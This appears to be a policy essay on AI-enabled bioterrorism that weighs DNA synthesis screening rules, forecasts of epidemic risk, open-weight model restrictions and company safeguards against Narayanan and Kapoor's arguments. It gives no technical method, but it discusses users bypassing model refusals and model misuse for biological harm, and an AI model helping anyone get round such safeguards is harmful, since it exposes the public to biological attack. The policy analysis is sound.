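Screening software only helps if suppliers use it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 from Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied to the suppliers that screen, an order placed with a random supplier would be checked effectively about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Attackers who knew which suppliers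 were lax would order from those, so another target is to keep that information from them.

### What the law requires in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening, known as NSTM-6, to replace the 2024 framework. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

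The policy has real penalties. An institution can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative sets all this out in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The federal policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federal and private customers may screen them all, but no federal rule requires it to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, are pending. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer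 is, and gives the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Until such a law passes, most of the American private market relies on voluntary screening. California has additional requirements for DNA orders by its public universities.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would legally require screening in the European Union. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also points to initiatives in the United Kingdom and New Zealand and suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

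Few experts oppose Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred defence, which has about as much support as any measure in AI policy. In June 2026, the heads of the major AI companies joined AI sceptics, safety organisations and leading biologists in asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory (GEN, *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*). By December 2026, however, the defence still covered only part of one country's market, so a government that gave up model-level safeguards now would be relying on an incomplete defence.

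### Biology is hard to patch

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about defence partly because of computer security, where defenders can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines in days. Their 2025 essay extends this pattern to biosecurity and gives only one example, that AI can improve the software that looks for dangerous sequences.

The example is sound, and the Microsoft-led study followed the same course. Researchers found a weakness, software makers repaired it, and the programs caught more. But only this part of biological defence is software. Once a pathogen is spreading, a vaccine is the equivalent of a patch. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December, which was exceptionally fast. Most of the world then waited months for a dose. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine,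 but people still have to test it, manufacture it and agree to take it.

A defence can also be better in principle without being in place. Two weeks after his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, O'Keefe published a follow-up whose title states that "widespread access to defense-dominant technologies can still increase risk". Suppose, for example, that an AI system helped vaccine makers more than it helped attackers. An attacker could use it the day it came out, but vaccine makers would need factories, trials and public money before anyone was safer, so the public would be in more danger for some time.

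Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise defences that act before an attack, and this objection does not apply to those. It makes them more important, because a failure at that stage is hard to repair. That is also a reason to have several of them, including some in the model.

### Who pays for downstream defence

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They say AI developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, but that no legal tool exists to make them do so.

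The new American policy on synthetic DNA puts the work and expense of screening on organisations other than AI companies. Suppliers must pay for software, customer checks and record-keeping. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes three American experts who all welcome screening but see burdens or gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Drew Endy of Stanford notes that NIST must do a lot in a short time with no certainty of funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls screening one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals.

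There are two good replies. First, the public can reasonably pay much of the cost of downstream defences, because they also protect against attackers who never use AI, and vaccines and hospitals protect against natural epidemics. Second, major American DNA suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, because careful firms must now compete with firms that skip the checks.

Cost favours keeping some defences in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the "least cost avoider" principle, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. That is probably the email provider in the case of phishing, but it may well be the AI company when someone asks a detailed question about a pandemic virus, since the company can block the answer for a few per cent of its running costs.

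### Combining the defences

*Deterrence by Resilience*, the most thorough recent plan for American biosecurity, supports defences both in the model and outside it. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) published it in August, from a project at Harvard's Belfer Center led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, President Biden's homeland security adviser. They conclude that biological risk increasingly resembles a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risk, though it remains distinct from both. Governments can control synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment because they are physical, like nuclear material, but the knowledge and the AI tools spread like software.

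Much of the report is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's position. It recommends compulsory customer and sequence screening, nationwide wastewater testing for signs of disease, a trust fund to pay for early warning, and improving investigators' ability to trace an outbreak to its source. It also argues that resilience deters attacks, because an attacker has less to gain from attacking a country that detects an outbreak early and recovers quickly.

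But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want federal rules for AI models above set levels of computing power and biological ability. Developers would have to test these models for biological risks before release, monitor them for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A new federal office would oversee access to the most sensitive biological data. Companies that submitted to independent audits and thorough testing could get tax credits or some protection from lawsuits.

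Narayanan and Kapoor already accept monitoring and incident reporting. They disagree with the Belfer report about compute thresholds, which they consider arbitrary, and about what testing is for. In their 2024 post, they argued that red teaming cannot show whether a model can be misused, because every model can be, and that outside testers should use it to warn defenders of what attackers are becoming able to do.

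## Should governments act on forecasts or wait for demonstrated harm?

Any rule that limits AI models before someone has used one in a biological attack relies on a forecast that someone will. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such forecasts. They were writing about human extinction, which has no precedent, so their argument may not fully apply to bioterrorism, which has a few precedents.

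### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can defend a probability by induction or deduction. Induction means counting past events in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers. Deduction requires a reliable model of how the event comes about. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids, though nobody has ever seen one hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know the physics. Without a reference class or a model, the forecaster can only offer a personal judgement.

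Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of extinction from AI are all personal judgements and vary wildly. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that they consider the best exercise of its type, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the risk by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median estimate among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why track records, which normally help us decide whom to believe, fail for rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. To be 95% sure that F would outscore G, we would have to compare about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. G is wrong only about very unlikely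 events, and each of these errors barely affects the score. Yet a government that trusted G could overestimate the probability of a catastrophe ten-thousandfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI's progress on tests and its economic effects, because a forecaster can build up a record on those. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they show who predicts AI progress accurately. That is true, but a good record on AI progress doesn't show whether the same people can predict catastrophes accurately.

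### Is AI-enabled bioterrorism a speculative risk?

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use two examples to explain what they mean by a speculative risk. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, the outcome was already determined, and the 2% reflected the astronomers' ignorance, which further observations removed. The asteroid was a speculative risk because its true probability might have been zero and research could settle the matter. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk in this sense. If an analyst gives it a 10% chance in the next decade, more observation will not help much, since the outcome depends largely on events that have yet to happen.

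By this definition bioterrorism is not speculative either, since people have already committed it, as with the anthrax letters of 2001. But the danger AI adds might be speculative. It could be close to zero, and laboratory trials could tell us a good deal about it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply the term to this added danger, though it is what a restriction on AI models would try to reduce.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects AI to advance very fast, rejects the distinction. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. The middle half of Metaculus estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two skilled teams differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The group accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but only as a matter of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in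 2024 that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree.

Bioterrorism seems to fall in the middle. Forecasters roughly agree about risks with many past cases. Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biological risk experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave median probabilities of 0.85% and 1%, respectively, for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, and that they differed more about other biological risks.

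Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk of deliberate attacks in stages, from the number of people with the skill to the likely deaths. He used past attacks where there were any, reference classes from other fields where there were none, and a good deal of expert judgement. He put the yearly chance that a lone attacker or tiny group causes an epidemic at 0.15%, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI greatly improved the laboratory skills of science graduates and helped them plan, he thought the chance would be about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, respectively.

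This is better than a bare guess, because a critic can dispute each stage separately. But the top of each range is still at least seventy times the bottom.

### How a tenfold error changes the decision

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a ban on releasing the most capable open-weight models would cost society $20 billion a year in lost benefits and halve the epidemic risk that AI adds. Suppose also that an epidemic would cost $10 trillion.

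| Yearly chance of an epidemic added by AI | Expected harm without the ban | Harm the ban prevents | Cost of the ban | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion | Do not restrict |
| 1% | $100 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion | Restrict |

The two choices break even at a probability of 0.4%. If informed people can't agree whether the probability is 0.1% or 1%, the calculation won't settle their argument.

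However, a government that decides against the ban is also making a bet, namely that the probability is below 0.4%. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay made a similar objection, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if uncertainty weakens the case on both sides. Their answer in the essay is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle about the legitimacy of governments, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is broadly sympathetic to sceptics of imminent superintelligence, but still thinks the chance that they are wrong should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

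### How forecasts about AI and epidemics have fared

The largest survey of experts on this subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain abilities, or that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

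The median expert's initial forecast was 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25% without a package of safeguards and 0.4% with it. Under that package, developers would keep the parameters of frontier models private and stop users from bypassing the models' refusals, and the law would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

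Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

This considerably strengthens the case for early action. A government that had planned around the expected date would have been about five years late, and the experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the package of safeguards includes compulsory screening. But it also includes closed frontier models, which they oppose, and the headline figures don't show how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

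A second survey casts some doubt on the experts' forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the central tasks, but only 5% did. Forecasters had therefore underestimated AI's performance on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that test scores are a poor guide to practical effects.

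The median forecast in the second survey also put the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.3%, on a slightly broader definition, although o3 had by then met the condition that forecasters in the first survey expected to multiply the risk by five. The middle half of the second survey's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. When the forecasters learned the trial's result, their median fell to 0.2%.

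Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who does use such numbers to trust superforecasters over AI experts. Superforecasters did come closest on the laboratory trial, with a median forecast of 16%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them no more accurate overall than domain experts on 38 questions from 2022. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

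### Policies that make sense at either probability

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that don't depend on the forecast. A policy should help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. It should also be acceptable to people with a wide range of values, and avoid limits on freedom that they could reasonably reject. In the invented example, a screening law that cost $1 billion a year and prevented half of the added risk would be worth having whether that risk was 0.1% or 1%.

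Promoting open-weight models does not pass this test, as the 2025 essay more or less admits, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Openness could also backfire in biology if models became much better at teaching laboratory work. The test therefore counts against a firm commitment to openness as well as against a ban.

Reasonable rejection is harder to apply. The AI Futures Project asks whether government action against discrimination by AI would pass this test, since such action also relies on contested beliefs. In biology, the answer can change with the evidence. Governments already limit who may keep the most dangerous pathogens, and few people object, because nobody doubts what those pathogens can do. If a new laboratory trial found that AI made novices competent, rejecting limits on AI models would be much less reasonable.

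Besides the three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention, the May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that a precaution is more extraordinary when a less restrictive measure would work. This helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor support compulsory DNA screening but oppose licences for AI models, although both measures act early and burden honest people. Screening affects a narrow class of purchases, whereas a licence affects a tool people use for almost everything.

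### What a few months are worth

Their practical objection to nonproliferation depends less on forecasts. If open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, attackers can soon get an equivalent model elsewhere, so the ban in the example might prevent only a tenth of the added risk instead of half. Even at a probability of 1%, it would then prevent $10 billion of harm and cost $20 billion. The benefit would exceed the cost only if the probability were above 2%.

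Governments would have to keep tightening a restriction to make it last. After restricting open-weight models, they might have to limit online access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. They also warn that a country relying mainly on restrictions would be vulnerable if a technical breakthrough suddenly made models cheap to train.

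They give two precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised any distribution of bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people whose instructions knowingly aided a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. (Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a precedent on the other side: terrorism with dynamite led to much wider surveillance by the FBI.)

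These cases show that early fears can produce bad laws. They are weaker guides to biology, because a pathogen can keep spreading after the initial attack, unlike the damage from a bomb. An AI model can also suggest a correction based on a photograph of a failed experiment, which a page of instructions can't do.

The AI Futures Project doubts that wide availability makes a society better at responding to shocks. It says that after a terrorist attack, a government could tighten sanctions more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving companies alone, because it expects companies to reach dangerous capabilities first.

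Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release can give defenders useful time. Software makers can repair many flaws in a few months, but the American screening policy of November 2026 needs eleven months to take full effect. A short delay would therefore help biological defence mainly if governments had already started work.

### Waiting for proof, or agreeing on triggers

With bioterrorism, waiting for demonstrated harm could mean waiting for an epidemic. The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor's attitude to speculative risks with that of commentators in early 2020 who thought predicting a COVID-19 pandemic required too many unproven assumptions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because doctors were already counting cases then, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want immediate action on DNA orders and dangerous materials. The comparison is a better objection to their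 opposition to restricting models while those other defences are unfinished.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises the 2025 essay highly but asks what happens if it is wrong. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, and that this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations".

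They reply that resilience helps wherever the danger comes from. They note that computer security has already adapted to tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match. But they admit that attackers once had the advantage, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. A similar period in biology could kill many people. Some resilience measures also work only against known dangers. A DNA supplier can't screen for a sequence that nobody has recognised as harmful, though hospitals and disease monitoring would still help.

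In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) proposes a middle course between acting on a forecast and waiting for an attack. He recalls a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had agreed beforehand that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and hospital data showed nothing unusual.

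He wants similar triggers for AI, each with a measure attached:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. This calls for independent testing of models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for ways to mark and trace AI designs.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. This calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

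Panjabi agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI has not removed the physical barriers. They advise governments to be ready to change course, and his triggers would make that advice somewhat more specific. But "substantially" needs a number, and nobody would notice that the trigger had been met unless several of the measures were already running.

A repeat of the laboratory trial could supply the number. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said that if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, they would raise their estimate of the yearly outbreak risk to 0.7%. A government could agree now to restrict open-weight releases if a trial produced that result. The government would need the result before the developer published the model, since nobody can withdraw published weights.

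### What companies and legislators have already done

Developers have not waited for proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters against help with biological weapons and better security against theft of the model's parameters. After tests that included the planning trial, the company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, though it had not established that it was. Thompson (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release to the broader public because of the model's skill at hacking.

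Such decisions are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they object to using catastrophe forecasts in public policy but accept that companies may find them helpful. A weakness of voluntary caution is that a competitor can decide differently. Panjabi similarly complains that the accord several large AI companies signed at the White House in October 2026 leaves them largely free to judge when a risk is serious enough to act on.

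Some state laws require AI developers to take precautions. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply before harm occurs, but they mainly require disclosure, which Narayanan and Kapoor support.

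The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and restrict a model's access to the market. This power is much closer to the licensing that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, but unlike a general ban, it lets the regulator respond to evidence about a particular model.
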